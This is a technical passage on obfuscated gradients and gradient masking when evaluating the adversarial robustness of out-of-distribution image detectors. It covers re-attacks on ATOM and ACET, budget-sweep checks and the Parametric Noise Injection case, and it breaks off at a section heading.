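The term "obfuscated gradients" comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Most were meant to stop an attacker from changing a classifier's label. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks tailored to them defeated six completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers. The other two used adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues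 still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. These results are old and mostly concern classifiers, so they don't tell us how common the problem is among current detectors.

Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design inevitably spoils the gradient. When a network learns to spoil its gradient during training, they call it gradient masking. Attacks fail in much the same way in both cases, so evaluators can reasonably treat them as one problem. Learned masking is the greater concern in OOD detection.

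### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

*Shattered gradients* are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because some step of the computation isn't differentiable. One example is ROWL, an earlier detector that adds a background class to the classifier and scores an input 0 if the classifier chooses that class and 1 otherwise. The gradient of this score is zero almost everywhere, so PGD on it makes no progress.

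But the probability of the background class, which determines the score, varies smoothly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked this probability instead in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection via Informative Outlier Mining*, which introduced ATOM. On CIFAR-10, with small patches cropped from scene photographs as outliers, ROWL accepted every outlier attacked this way.

ROWL's AUROC was still 49.48%, but this is due to ties, not partial robustness. ROWL assigns a score of 1 to 98.96% of CIFAR-10 test images and to all the attacked outliers, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half correct. The conservative AUC would be zero.

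Shattering can also happen before the network sees the image. If a detector first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, small changes to the image usually have no effect, and the gradient is again zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the rounding step $g$ as usual when they compute the score, but treating it as the identity when they compute the gradient:

$$\nabla_x S(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla S(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

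This works when $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps.

*Stochastic gradients* arise when a detector randomises its computation, for example by cropping the image at random before scoring it. Each gradient is computed for one random crop, but the attacker wants to raise the average score over all crops. Suppose the gradient of the average score has length 1 and the randomness adds a perpendicular component of length 10. The cosine of the angle between a single sampled gradient and the gradient of the average score is then about 0.1. Averaging 100 independent samples shrinks the random component to about 1 and raises the cosine to about 0.7. Athalye and colleagues average gradients in this way at every step, which slows the attack but restores a useful direction.

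*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation, in which the gradient is a product of many factors. Gradients could vanish in AROS, the detector that returns features to a resting point. If each step of such a system halves the distance to the resting point, 160 steps multiply the gradient by $2^{-160}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

Part of this effect is real robustness. But a larger perturbation might move the features towards a different resting point with a very different score, and the zero gradient would not reveal this. That possibility is a reason to test such detectors carefully, but it does not show that AROS has the flaw.

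Some defences clean up an image through a long loop $g$. Athalye and colleagues attack them without differentiating through the loop. They write the image as $x = h(z)$ and search over $z$, where $h$ is differentiable and the loop leaves its outputs unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$.

### Why training on outliers hides the gradient

A detector can lose its gradients even if it has no unusual components. Training on perturbed outliers is meant to make the score flat throughout the perturbation ball, but it may flatten the score only where the training attack searches.

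Bitterwolf and colleagues describe how the gradient can become exactly zero around an outlier. If every ReLU in a layer receives a negative input, the layer outputs only zeros, so slight changes to the pixels don't affect the later layers.

The gradient stays zero only until some unit switches on. Switching on a first-layer unit with weight vector $w$ and pre-activation $-a$ requires an L2 change to the network's input of at least $a/\|w\|_2$. If $a = 2$ and $\|w\|_2 = 10$, the unit can switch on at a distance of 0.2, well inside a ball of radius 1.0.

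A one-dimensional score shows what this does to an attack. Let $t$ be the change to the outlier, with $|t| \le 1$, and let

$$S(t) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\max\!\big(0,\; 1 - |t - 0.7|/0.05\big).$$

The score is 0.1 almost everywhere but has a narrow peak that rises to 0.9 at $t = 0.7$. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the unaltered outlier, but an attacker can fool it by moving the outlier from $t = 0$ to $t = 0.7$. PGD started at $t = 0$ never moves because the gradient there is zero.

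Random starts help only if one lands on the peak, which covers 5% of the allowed range. Five restarts have about a 23% chance of hitting it, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The odds can be much worse in higher dimensions. A peak that covers 5% of the range in each of three directions fills only 1/8,000 of the allowed region.

Even an attack with a lucky start can fail if its step size is too large. From $t = 0.66$, where the score is 0.26, a step of 0.1 overshoots the peak and leaves the attack stuck at $t = 0.76$. An attack with backtracking rejects that step because it lowers the score, then halves the step size and reaches $t = 0.71$, where the score is 0.74 and the detector accepts the outlier.

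The same problem can occur in training. If the training attack starts at the outlier and never leaves the flat part, it returns a score of 0.1, so the loss is low and training doesn't lower the peak. Training does remove gentle slopes, because the attack can climb them and raise the loss. Over time, the only high-scoring points left could be those that the training attack cannot reach. An evaluation with a similar attack would also miss these points, so the network would look robust.

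Nonzero gradients can also point an attack in the wrong direction. Near an outlier where all ten class probabilities are close to 10%, which class is largest is almost arbitrary. Suppose "frog" leads with 10.1%. The confidence gradient then points towards raising "frog", and the attack may stall at 30%, although the same budget could have raised "ship" to 95%. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD's confidence is hard to attack for this reason, since the attack has to maximise the confidence in an essentially random class. An attacker can instead run a separate attack for every class, which takes ten times the compute on CIFAR-10.

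### The choice of starting image

Random starts can weaken an attack, even though they are standard practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this when they attacked their GOOD detectors trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They used the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, which by default starts at a random point within this budget. The random start often moved the image into a region where the network's output was completely flat, and the attack got stuck. They therefore limited the random start to changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value.

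This was not enough, because most of the outliers lay in flat regions. Bitterwolf and colleagues then tried starting the attack from a version of the outlier with as much contrast as the budget allows. Pixel values above 0.7 become 1, and all others drop by 0.3, to a minimum of zero. In their experience, these images were more likely to have a usable gradient. They then ran 200 steps of PGD with backtracking, since a step of the wrong size could easily return the attack to a flat region.

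They also attacked each detector starting from the best images they had found against all the others. This mattered most for CEDA, which, without these transferred images, looked much more robust than it was. CEDA's training objective is similar to that of outlier exposure, but it penalises the logarithm of the confidence on training outliers instead of the cross-entropy to uniform. Given this similarity, Bitterwolf and colleagues were surprised that outlier exposure behaved very differently in this respect. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one detector will work on a similar one.

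CEDA is a clearer case of obfuscated gradients than GOOD. Transferred images led to higher scores on CEDA within the same budget, which proves that damaging perturbations existed and that the earlier attacks had missed them. When the random start failed on GOOD, the gradient was zero at that point, but this did not show whether a damaging perturbation existed elsewhere in the ball.

No single starting image is best for every detector. For colour photographs, Meinke and colleagues later included a start with reduced contrast, whereas the start for digits had increased contrast. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their own figures may overestimate the robustness of some methods, despite their efforts to adapt their attacks.

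### The re-attack on ATOM and ACET

ATOM and ACET both train on perturbed outliers, and both looked robust in the original ATOM paper. Chen and colleagues attacked them with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, using 40 steps of PGD from a random start. ATOM's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 over six outlier sets is 97.3% in one version of the paper and 88.9% in another. The version with the lower figure also includes a stronger attack with 100 steps and five restarts, against which ATOM still averaged 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on CIFAR-100, while ACET averaged 76.3% and 48.8%.

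For ATOM, the attack lowered the probability of the extra out-of-distribution class, which is the score the detector uses. For ACET, it maximised the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, although the detection score was softmax confidence. This mismatch could help to explain a misleading result for ACET, but not for ATOM.

Meinke and colleagues attacked both detectors again. For each outlier, they combined three kinds of attack, all aimed at the final detection score:

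- The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack ran for 500 steps with five random restarts.
- A second version of PGD, with momentum and backtracking, ran for 200 steps from seven starting images. One was the outlier with its contrast reduced as far as the budget allows, three were random points in the ball, and three were copies of the outlier with a tiny amount of noise.
- The gradient-free Square Attack tried up to 5,000 altered images and kept the changes that raised the score.

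These starting images address different problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 moves a CIFAR image by an L2 distance of only about 0.006, which is enough to escape a single point where the gradient is zero, such as the exact minimum of a smooth loss, but not a flat region 0.2 wide. The random and low-contrast starts are better suited to flat regions of that size. Square Attack can make large changes at once, so a flat patch around the outlier does not necessarily stop it.

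Meinke and colleagues tested the models that Chen and colleagues had released, along with new models they trained using the original code. For the new models, they changed the network and the training outliers and reduced the training budget to 0.01. They attacked all the models with an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The table shows the AUROC under attack in per cent. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images for detectors trained on CIFAR-100.

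| Training data | Detector | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, released | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, retrained | 21.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET, released | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET, retrained | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, released | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
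| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, retrained | 50.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET, released | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET, retrained | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 12.8 |

Three of the four released models had almost no robustness. Every image within 0.01 of an outlier is also within 8/255 of it, so the original attack's search range included the damaging perturbations that Meinke and colleagues found. The original figures for these three models were therefore far too high, whatever the reason.

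The released ACET model for CIFAR-10 is an exception, with an AUROC of at least 80.5% on all four outlier sets. It did much better than the retrained one, which contradicts the statement by Meinke and colleagues that the released models did even worse than the retrained ones. Their statement is true of ATOM on most of the outlier sets. The other exception is the retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-100, with an AUROC between 50.3% and 80.7%.

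These exceptions suggest that robustness depends on the particular trained network as much as on the training method, so a good result for one ACET model is weak evidence about another. Bitterwolf and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 ACET model kept an AUROC of 88.0% on attacked house numbers at the same budget, compared with 87.6% for the released model and 4.6% for the retrained one. Meinke and colleagues also observed that training with either method could give inconsistent results, sometimes with almost no robustness.

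The two models that survived each lost the most accuracy of the four models for their dataset. The released ACET model was 2.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an undefended network of the same design, and the retrained ATOM model was 9.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The released ATOM models lost no accuracy. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a network can resist a weak training attack with little loss of accuracy by making its high-scoring points hard to find, while real flatness reduces accuracy more.

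### Uneven results across outlier sets

The low figures for the retrained CIFAR-10 models do not hold for all photographs. Meinke and colleagues tested these models on more outlier sets and measured the following AUROCs before and after the attack.

| Outliers | ATOM | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 77.3 → 12.1 | 89.2 → 2.5 |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 100.0 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 91.3 |
| iSUN scenes | 100.0 → 98.8 | 100.0 → 92.1 |
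| Textures | 97.5 → 74.7 | 98.0 → 41.6 |
| OpenImages | 73.4 → 22.3 | 81.7 → 5.6 |

The two LSUN sets come from the same kind of photograph, but one contains small patches cut from the photographs and the other contains whole photographs shrunk to CIFAR size. Both detectors would have seemed robust to an evaluator who had only the shrunken photographs, and broken to one who had only the patches.

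This may be because shrinking leaves traces in the pixels that make these images very easy to recognise. Both detectors separated them perfectly before the attack, so the attacker may have had a wider gap in scores to close. The attack may also have got stuck more often on these images, and we can't tell which happened from the AUROC alone.

The OpenImages row is the most revealing because the retrained models learned from perturbed images of that collection. The attack used new images from it and the same budget as in training, so an unfamiliar kind of outlier can't explain why ACET fell to 5.6%. The training attack probably missed many of the high-scoring points, a failure that Augustin and colleagues also suspected in their larger ACET network. A less likely explanation is that the model learned to resist attacks only around the particular images it trained on.

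Meinke and colleagues also attacked another group's classifier, which was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 images but had no training on outliers. At the same budget of 0.01, its AUROC fell only from 90.0% to 84.0% on house numbers and from 82.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100. It held up far better on these sets than either retrained CIFAR-10 model.

### Were the gradients at fault?

Meinke and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking these detectors to vanishing gradients. This is plausible, but their results don't isolate the cause because they report only the combined outcome of all their attacks, and we can't tell which attack succeeded against which model. If only Square Attack succeeded on an outlier, the gradients were probably useless there. If PGD succeeded from a different starting image, the gradients were useful in some parts of the ball and missing in others. If the self-adjusting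 PGD succeeded from an ordinary random start, the original attack may simply have used a poor step size or too few steps.

The re-attack therefore shows that the original evaluation overestimated the robustness of three released models, and obfuscated gradients are a likely reason. It shows less about the two models that withstood it. Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack might well lower the figures for ATOM on CIFAR-100 further.

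## Raising the perturbation budget to test the attack

When an attack fails, an evaluator can give it an easier task. A larger budget gives the attack more images to choose from, and with a large enough budget a successful image is certain to exist. If the attack still fails, the fault lies with the attack. Athalye and colleagues include two checks of this kind in their list of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

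1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack, which suggests that the iterative attack gets stuck.
2. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients, succeeds more often than an attack that does.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling within the ball finds damaging perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
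5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They wrote the list for classifiers and warned that it may not cover every case. The third and fifth signs concern the budget, and an evaluator can look for both with a *budget sweep*, which repeats one attack at increasing budgets and plots the resulting AUROC.

### Why the curve has to reach zero

Let $M_\epsilon(x)$ be the highest score the detector gives any point in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an outlier $x$, and let $W(\epsilon)$ be the detector's worst-case AUROC at that radius.

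Every image within 1.0 of an outlier is also within 2.0 of it, so increasing the budget cannot lower $M_\epsilon(x)$ or raise $W(\epsilon)$.

A large enough ball also contains every image. No two valid CIFAR images are more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ apart in L2 distance. At that radius, the ball around any outlier covers all valid images, and $M_\epsilon(x)$ is the highest score that any image can get. No in-distribution image can score higher, so

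$$W(\sqrt{3072}) = \Pr\Big(S(x_{\text{in}}) > \max_{z \in [0,1]^{3072}} S(z)\Big) = 0.$$

Suppose an attack at this radius leaves an AUROC of 20%, with no credit for ties. Then the in-distribution image scores higher than the attacked outlier in a fifth of all pairs. In each of these pairs, the in-distribution image lies inside the outlier's perturbation ball, so the attacker could have submitted it instead. The evaluator can therefore identify a better point that the attack missed. This holds for any network and any score that depends only on the image.

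The result is exactly zero only if ties earn no credit, as in the conservative AUC. Under the usual formula, a completely successful attack can appear to level off at 50%.

On a real test set, the curve should reach zero well before 55.4. Let $x^*$ be the in-distribution test image with the highest score. Once the radius reaches the distance from an outlier to $x^*$, the attacker can replace the outlier with a copy of $x^*$, and no in-distribution test image scores higher. If the pixel values of two unrelated photographs vary independently around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, they are typically $\sqrt{3072 \times 2 \times 0.25^2} \approx 19.6$ apart. A working attack should therefore bring the AUROC for most outliers to zero by a radius of roughly 20, and usually much sooner.

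The same idea gives a reference curve that needs no gradients. At each radius, the evaluator moves every outlier in a straight line towards $x^*$ as far as the budget allows and records the score of the resulting blend. If PGD finds a lower score than the blend, it has missed a better point at that radius. The evaluator should keep the blends out of the attack under test. Otherwise, the attack would pass at large radii by copying $x^*$, even if its gradients were useless.

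### From large radii to small ones

If an attack fails at a radius of 55.4, the evaluator has reason to suspect its results at 1.0, the radius they care about. The failure doesn't prove that the attack missed anything at 1.0.

The suspicion is reasonable because the attack starts at the same outliers and uses the same network at every budget. If the gradient is zero around an outlier, an attack that starts there won't move, whether the budget is 1 or 50. But a larger ball is harder to search. An attack might find the best image within 1.0 of an outlier and still get stuck at a local maximum 10 units away when the budget is larger. Its failure at the large radius would then not be evidence that it fails at the small one.

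Recording how far each attacked image moves helps separate these cases. If the images barely move from the original outliers even with a budget of 50, the obstacle is close to the start and also affects the small-budget attack. If they move 10 units before stopping, the obstacle lies outside the ball of radius 1.0.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can change the whole input. This is true of images but not of every kind of data. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, describe a detector for fraudulent accounts in a network, which checks whether an account's features fit those of its neighbours. Its score is

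$$S = \sum_j \big[\operatorname{softplus}(a_j + c_j) - \operatorname{softplus}(a_j)\big], \qquad \operatorname{softplus}(s) = \log(1+e^s),$$

where $a_j$ depends on the account's own features and $c_j$ on its neighbours. The slope of softplus is always between 0 and 1, so each term is at most $\max(c_j, 0)$, whatever the account's features are. If these limits add up to 3 and legitimate accounts score around 10, an attacker who can change only the account's features will never succeed, even with an unlimited budget. A curve that levels off above zero is then correct. The attacker would have to change the account's connections as well.

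### Four kinds of curve

As the perturbation budget grows, an image detector's AUROC can collapse early, fall gradually to zero, level off or rise. Azizmalayeri and colleagues published an L-infinity sweep that shows all four patterns, although it stops far short of the radius at which the AUROC must be zero. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. "Inliers" are in-distribution images, and the same logic applies to them because a larger budget cannot raise the lowest score that an attacker can reach.

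| Detector | Attacked images | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on pixels | Outliers | 81.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Vision Transformer, softmax | Outliers | 97.5 | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| HAT, softmax | Outliers | 77.0 | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| ATD | Outliers | 94.3 | 91.9 | 86.2 |
| OpenGAN on features | Outliers | 97.1 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| ALOE, softmax | Inliers | 84.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| Vision Transformer, OpenMax | Inliers | 98.4 | 33.9 | 34.6 |

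**Early collapse** is the easiest pattern to interpret. OpenGAN on pixels drops to 5.2% at half the usual budget, so the attack works and the detector is not robust at that budget. A weak attack could not cause this drop, so there is no need to test a larger budget.

A working attack should lower a robust detector's AUROC gradually as the budget grows. HAT loses about 11 points over each half of the budget range, while ATD loses 2.4 points over the first half and 5.7 over the second. These curves give no sign that the attack is stuck, but they don't prove that it is strong. Both curves end at 8/255, an L2 length of at most 1.74, so they don't show whether the AUROC would keep falling to zero at larger budgets.

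Detectors' performance falls at different rates as the budget grows, which can change which detector looks best. In the sweep by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO did better than every other method at every budget they tested, except that ATOM was slightly ahead when they attacked outliers with a budget of 1/255. At 8/255 HALO was 15 points ahead, so an operator who expects larger attacks would have chosen the wrong detector by comparing them only at the smallest budget.

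If the score levels off above zero at a radius of 55.4, the attack has failed. At a small radius, a plateau may be real, or the attack may have stopped making progress. ALOE loses 17.6 points when the inlier budget rises from zero to 4/255, but only 0.3 more when it doubles to 8/255. HAT loses 10.5 points at each step under the same inlier attack. ALOE's plateau is therefore suspicious, although a detector could really have a curve of this shape.

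The plateau for OpenGAN on features has another possible cause. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran OpenGAN in training mode, as its developers do, and they warn that this leaks information between the images in a batch. An image's score then depends partly on the other images. The budget argument requires each score to depend only on the image being scored, so it doesn't strictly apply to this detector.

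If a detector's AUROC rises on the same test images when the perturbation budget grows, the attack at the larger budget was not the best possible, whatever the radius. The perturbed images found at 4/255 are also allowed at 8/255, so reusing them would have given the lower AUROC. The OpenMax detector's AUROC rises from 33.9% at 4/255 to 34.6% at 8/255. If both attacks used the same test images, the second must have missed better perturbations. The difference is only 0.7 points, so a different random selection of images could also explain it. In either case, the detector is far worse than chance at 4/255, and the rise is no evidence in its favour.

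### Uniform noise and a score of 99.99%

A sweep over perturbation budgets could help explain RATIO's result on uniform noise. Yin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.99% for their CIFAR-10 RATIO model both without an attack and after an attack at an L2 radius of 1.0. The detector may be extremely robust on these images, or the attack may have been ineffective.

The geometry makes robustness plausible. Each value in a noise image is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. The expected squared distance from a noise image to a fixed image with pixel values $c_i$ is

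$$\sum_{i=1}^{3072}\Big[\tfrac{1}{12} + \big(c_i - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{3072}{12} = 256.$$

A noise image is therefore typically at least 16 away from any given photograph, and a perturbation of length 1.0 covers at most a sixteenth of that distance. Distance alone cannot explain the result, because Augustin and colleagues reduced the plain classifier's AUROC on uniform noise to 9.4% at the same radius, so an attack can succeed without bringing the noise near a photograph. For RATIO to be robust, its score must also be fairly flat around the noise images.

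There is also reason to suspect the attack, because Yin and colleagues maximised the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. The gradient of that loss vanishes where all class probabilities are equal, and RATIO trains them to be equal around outliers. However, the same attack lowered DAT's AUROC on uniform noise, so it does not fail on noise against every model.

An AUROC this close to 100% can also hide an attack's progress. If the attack raises the confidence on every noise image from 10% to 15%, but nearly all CIFAR-10 images score above 20%, the AUROC hardly changes. The evaluator should therefore plot the average outlier score next to the AUROC. Augustin and colleagues plotted average confidence against L2 radius for outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. All their models except RATIO and ACET became overconfident as the radius grew.

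A sweep of RATIO on uniform noise would support the claim of robustness only if it met three conditions. First, the average score should start to rise at some radius, which would show that the attack can make progress from noise. Second, the AUROC should then fall, reaching zero by a radius of about 21. This is the typical distance from a noise image to a photograph whose pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Third, the attack should still find no successes at radius 1.0 when the evaluator shrinks each successful perturbation from a larger radius to length 1.0 and restarts from there.

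If the AUROC were still 99.99% at a radius of 30, the attack would certainly have failed there. The AUROC at a radius of 1.0 would then be little evidence of robustness, especially if the attack had barely changed the images. Results at only one radius don't show whether the detector is robust or the attack failed.

### False alarms

The curve can plateau because the attack's steps are too few or too short to use a larger budget. An attack with $N$ steps of length $\eta$ can move an image by at most $N\eta$. Forty steps of length 0.1 can move it by at most 4.0, so the curve stays flat as the budget rises from 4 to 55.4, even if every gradient is perfect.

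The steps therefore have to grow with the budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the step size to $2.5\,\epsilon/N$, which allows a total movement of $2.5\,\epsilon$, enough to cross the full $2\epsilon$ width of the ball. Lyons Keenan and colleagues follow the same rule, using 40 steps of 0.5/255 at a budget of 8/255. If an evaluator kept these settings while raising the budget, the attack could move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from its starting point, and raising the budget much beyond that would not strengthen the attack.

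Scaling the step size creates a different problem, because a large step can jump over the high-scoring region that the attack should climb. With 40 steps and a budget of 55.4, each step is about 3.5 long, more than three times the radius of the usual L2 test. Keeping the steps at 0.1 and the total movement at $2.5\,\epsilon$ would take 1,385 steps. Coarse steps might also explain the rise for the OpenMax detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with only ten steps, so the step size doubled from 1/255 to 2/255 between the two budgets.

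The evaluator can check whether the steps are too coarse by repeating the attack with more steps. For HALO at 8/255, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the average AUROC under outlier attack fell from 80.15% with five steps to 79.59% with 40, and then only to 79.56% with 120. Azizmalayeri and colleagues needed about 50 steps before ATD's results settled. These numbers apply to one budget, and a larger ball may need more steps. A stable result does not prove that the attack is strong, because an attack with a zero gradient gives the same result after five steps as after 500.

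The budget an attack needs also depends on its starting image. Yin and colleagues trained one version of DAT with attacks that started from random noise instead of photographs. Because noise lies farther from real images, they raised the step size from 0.1 to 0.4 and the maximum number of steps from 50 to 105, which increased the farthest an attack could move an image from 5 to 42. With the original settings, an attack starting from noise might fail because it ran out of steps, and an evaluator might mistake that failure for robustness.

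Random starts can themselves cause a false alarm if their distance from the outlier grows with the budget. At a very large radius, a random start replaces most of the outlier with noise. The attack may then begin in a flat region that it would never have entered from the original image, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Including a start close to the outlier at every budget helps.

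The best image from the previous budget is another useful starting point. If the attack keeps the highest-scoring image it has seen, its curve can no longer rise. This gives a better estimate of the detector's robustness but removes one of the warning signs, so the evaluator should also plot the independent attacks.

### False reassurance

An attack can succeed at large radii and still miss adversarial examples at small ones. The one-dimensional score from the discussion of vanishing gradients is 0.1 almost everywhere, with a narrow peak that rises to 0.9 at a distance of 0.7 from the outlier. Suppose it also has a long slope that starts at a distance of 2, climbs steadily to 0.9 at a distance of 4 and stays there.

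With a budget of 1, each random start has a 5% chance of landing on the narrow peak, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten starts does. With a budget of 5, each start has a 30% chance of landing on the slope or beyond it, and the chance for ten starts rises to 97%. In the sweep, the attack will probably fail at small budgets and succeed at large ones, just as it would against a robust detector. With a threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.675 is enough to cross the threshold, although the curve suggests that the outlier is safe up to a distance of 3.

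A second kind of false reassurance arises when obfuscation slows the attack without stopping it. Suppose noise in the detector wastes part of every step, so that an attack with budget $\epsilon$ does only as well as the best attack with budget $0.7\,\epsilon$. The measured AUROC is then

$$\text{adversarial AUROC}(\epsilon) = W(0.7\,\epsilon).$$

This curve is the true one stretched horizontally. It still falls steadily to zero, so it passes both budget checks, but it overstates the detector's robustness at every radius before it reaches zero.

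In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defence for image classifiers, Parametric Noise Injection, that seems to have worked this way. It adds random noise inside the network, usually to the weights, and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. According to its original evaluation, the defence showed none of the five warning signs. Several other papers had also treated the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence did not depend on obfuscated gradients.

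Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the injected noise. Both versions used adversarial training, so the network without noise shows how much robustness comes from that alone. They then attacked the classifiers with ten steps of PGD and five random restarts. The ordinary attack computes each gradient with a single random draw $z$ of the noise. The stronger attack averages the gradients of the classification loss $\ell$ over $T$ draws before each step:

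$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x\, \ell(x, z_t), \qquad T = 25.$$

With 25 independent draws, the random part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of five. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the networks still classified correctly with the defence's default form of noise.

| L-infinity budget | No noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
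| 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add 4.8 points of accuracy at the smaller budget and 9.7 at the larger one. With averaged gradients, the noisy networks are 2.7 and 6.4 points less accurate than the networks without noise. Popovic and colleagues tried five forms of noise on the ResNet-50 and three on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In every case, the gain under ordinary PGD turned into a loss once they averaged the gradients.

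A one-step attack revealed the problem less reliably. On the transformer, the noisy networks still looked slightly better than the network without noise, even though the attack used averaged gradients. The evaluator needs to combine averaging with an iterative attack.

The noisy network still classified 62.7% of attacked images correctly at the smaller budget, so much of its robustness survived the stronger attack, which is consistent with the adversarial training it shares with the other network. The extra robustness that the noise had seemed to provide disappeared. A model can therefore have both real robustness and obfuscated gradients, and a steadily falling curve cannot show how much each contributes.

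These experiments tested classifiers, but the same problem could affect any detector with a random score. An evaluator would then average the gradients of the detection score instead of the classification loss. Averaging changes nothing for a detector with no randomness, such as RATIO, because every draw gives the same gradient. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list of checks, but they acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases.

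### When success is not the detector's mistake

A sweep has to go far beyond the usual budget to test the attack, and at those radii the attacked outlier may no longer be an outlier. At a radius of 55.4, the attacker could replace an image of a house number with a real photograph of a cat. A CIFAR-10 detector would be right to accept the photograph, but the AUROC would count the acceptance as an error.

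Against robust models, this change begins at much smaller radii. A robust model's confidence barely responds to scattered changes in pixels, so to raise it an attacker has to add features that resemble the class. Augustin and colleagues started with outliers and maximised the confidence in the most likely class, with L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3. On CIFAR-10, class features appeared in the images when the attacked model was trained with adversarial training, JEM, ACET or RATIO.

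Adversarial training and JEM gave high confidence before strong class features were visible, whereas the confidence of ACET and RATIO better matched what the images showed. When an attack at a radius of 2 succeeds, the resulting high confidence could therefore be a mistake for one detector but reasonable for another. Augustin and colleagues judged how well confidence matched the images by looking at examples, so the comparison is partly subjective.

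Yin and colleagues use a similar procedure to generate images and measure the results more quantitatively. They start with an image from 80 Million Tiny Images and follow the gradient that raises the logit of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. They then compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of the generated and real images are more alike.

For RATIO, 31 steps of length 0.2 moved each image by at most 6.2 and produced images with an FID of 22.0. For DAT, 33 steps of the same length moved each image by at most 6.6 and gave an FID of 9.1. BigGAN, a model built to generate images, has an FID of 14.7 on the same dataset. By this measure, the outliers perturbed against DAT resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than BigGAN's images do, so it would be odd to blame a detector for accepting them.

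The same thing happens with L-infinity budgets. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 32/255, the changes are plainly visible and often alter the label a person would give the image. They consider robustness to changes of that size irrelevant in practice.

At a budget of 16/255, whether an attack changes what an image shows depends on the attack, so an evaluator can't judge this from the budget alone. A gradient attack on a robust classifier made a frog image look partly like a deer. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network, or attacks that use no gradients, left the image's content recognisable.

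Forcing a model to ignore such changes also makes it less accurate on unaltered images. Addepalli and colleagues report that raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered this accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attribute large drops of this kind to a conflict in the training objective, which requires the network to label a picture "frog" even when it has started to look like a deer.

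The evaluator should use the large radii to judge the attack and the small radii to judge the detector. The boundary between the two ranges differs between models, so the evaluator has to find it by looking at the attacked images. Attacks on the plain classifier of Augustin and colleagues produced no class features even at a radius of 3, so its collapse at a radius of 1.0 was a real failure. When a robust detector's AUROC reaches zero at a radius of 6, the attacked images might show recognisable cats and lorries.

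## Checks that the budget test cannot replace

An attack can pass the budget test and still be weak at the radius being evaluated. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the Feature Scatter defence. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD fooled it on every image. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 67.5% under PGD but 39.0% under AutoAttack. A full sweep of budgets would have given some sign of PGD's weakness, because doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only six percentage points.

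The evaluator runs the other checks at the radius for which the developer claims robustness. Most of these checks come from research on classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the label changes. For a detector, the evaluator should compare the scores that two attacks reach on each outlier, because the attack with the lower overall AUROC may still have missed stronger perturbations of some outliers.

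### One step against many

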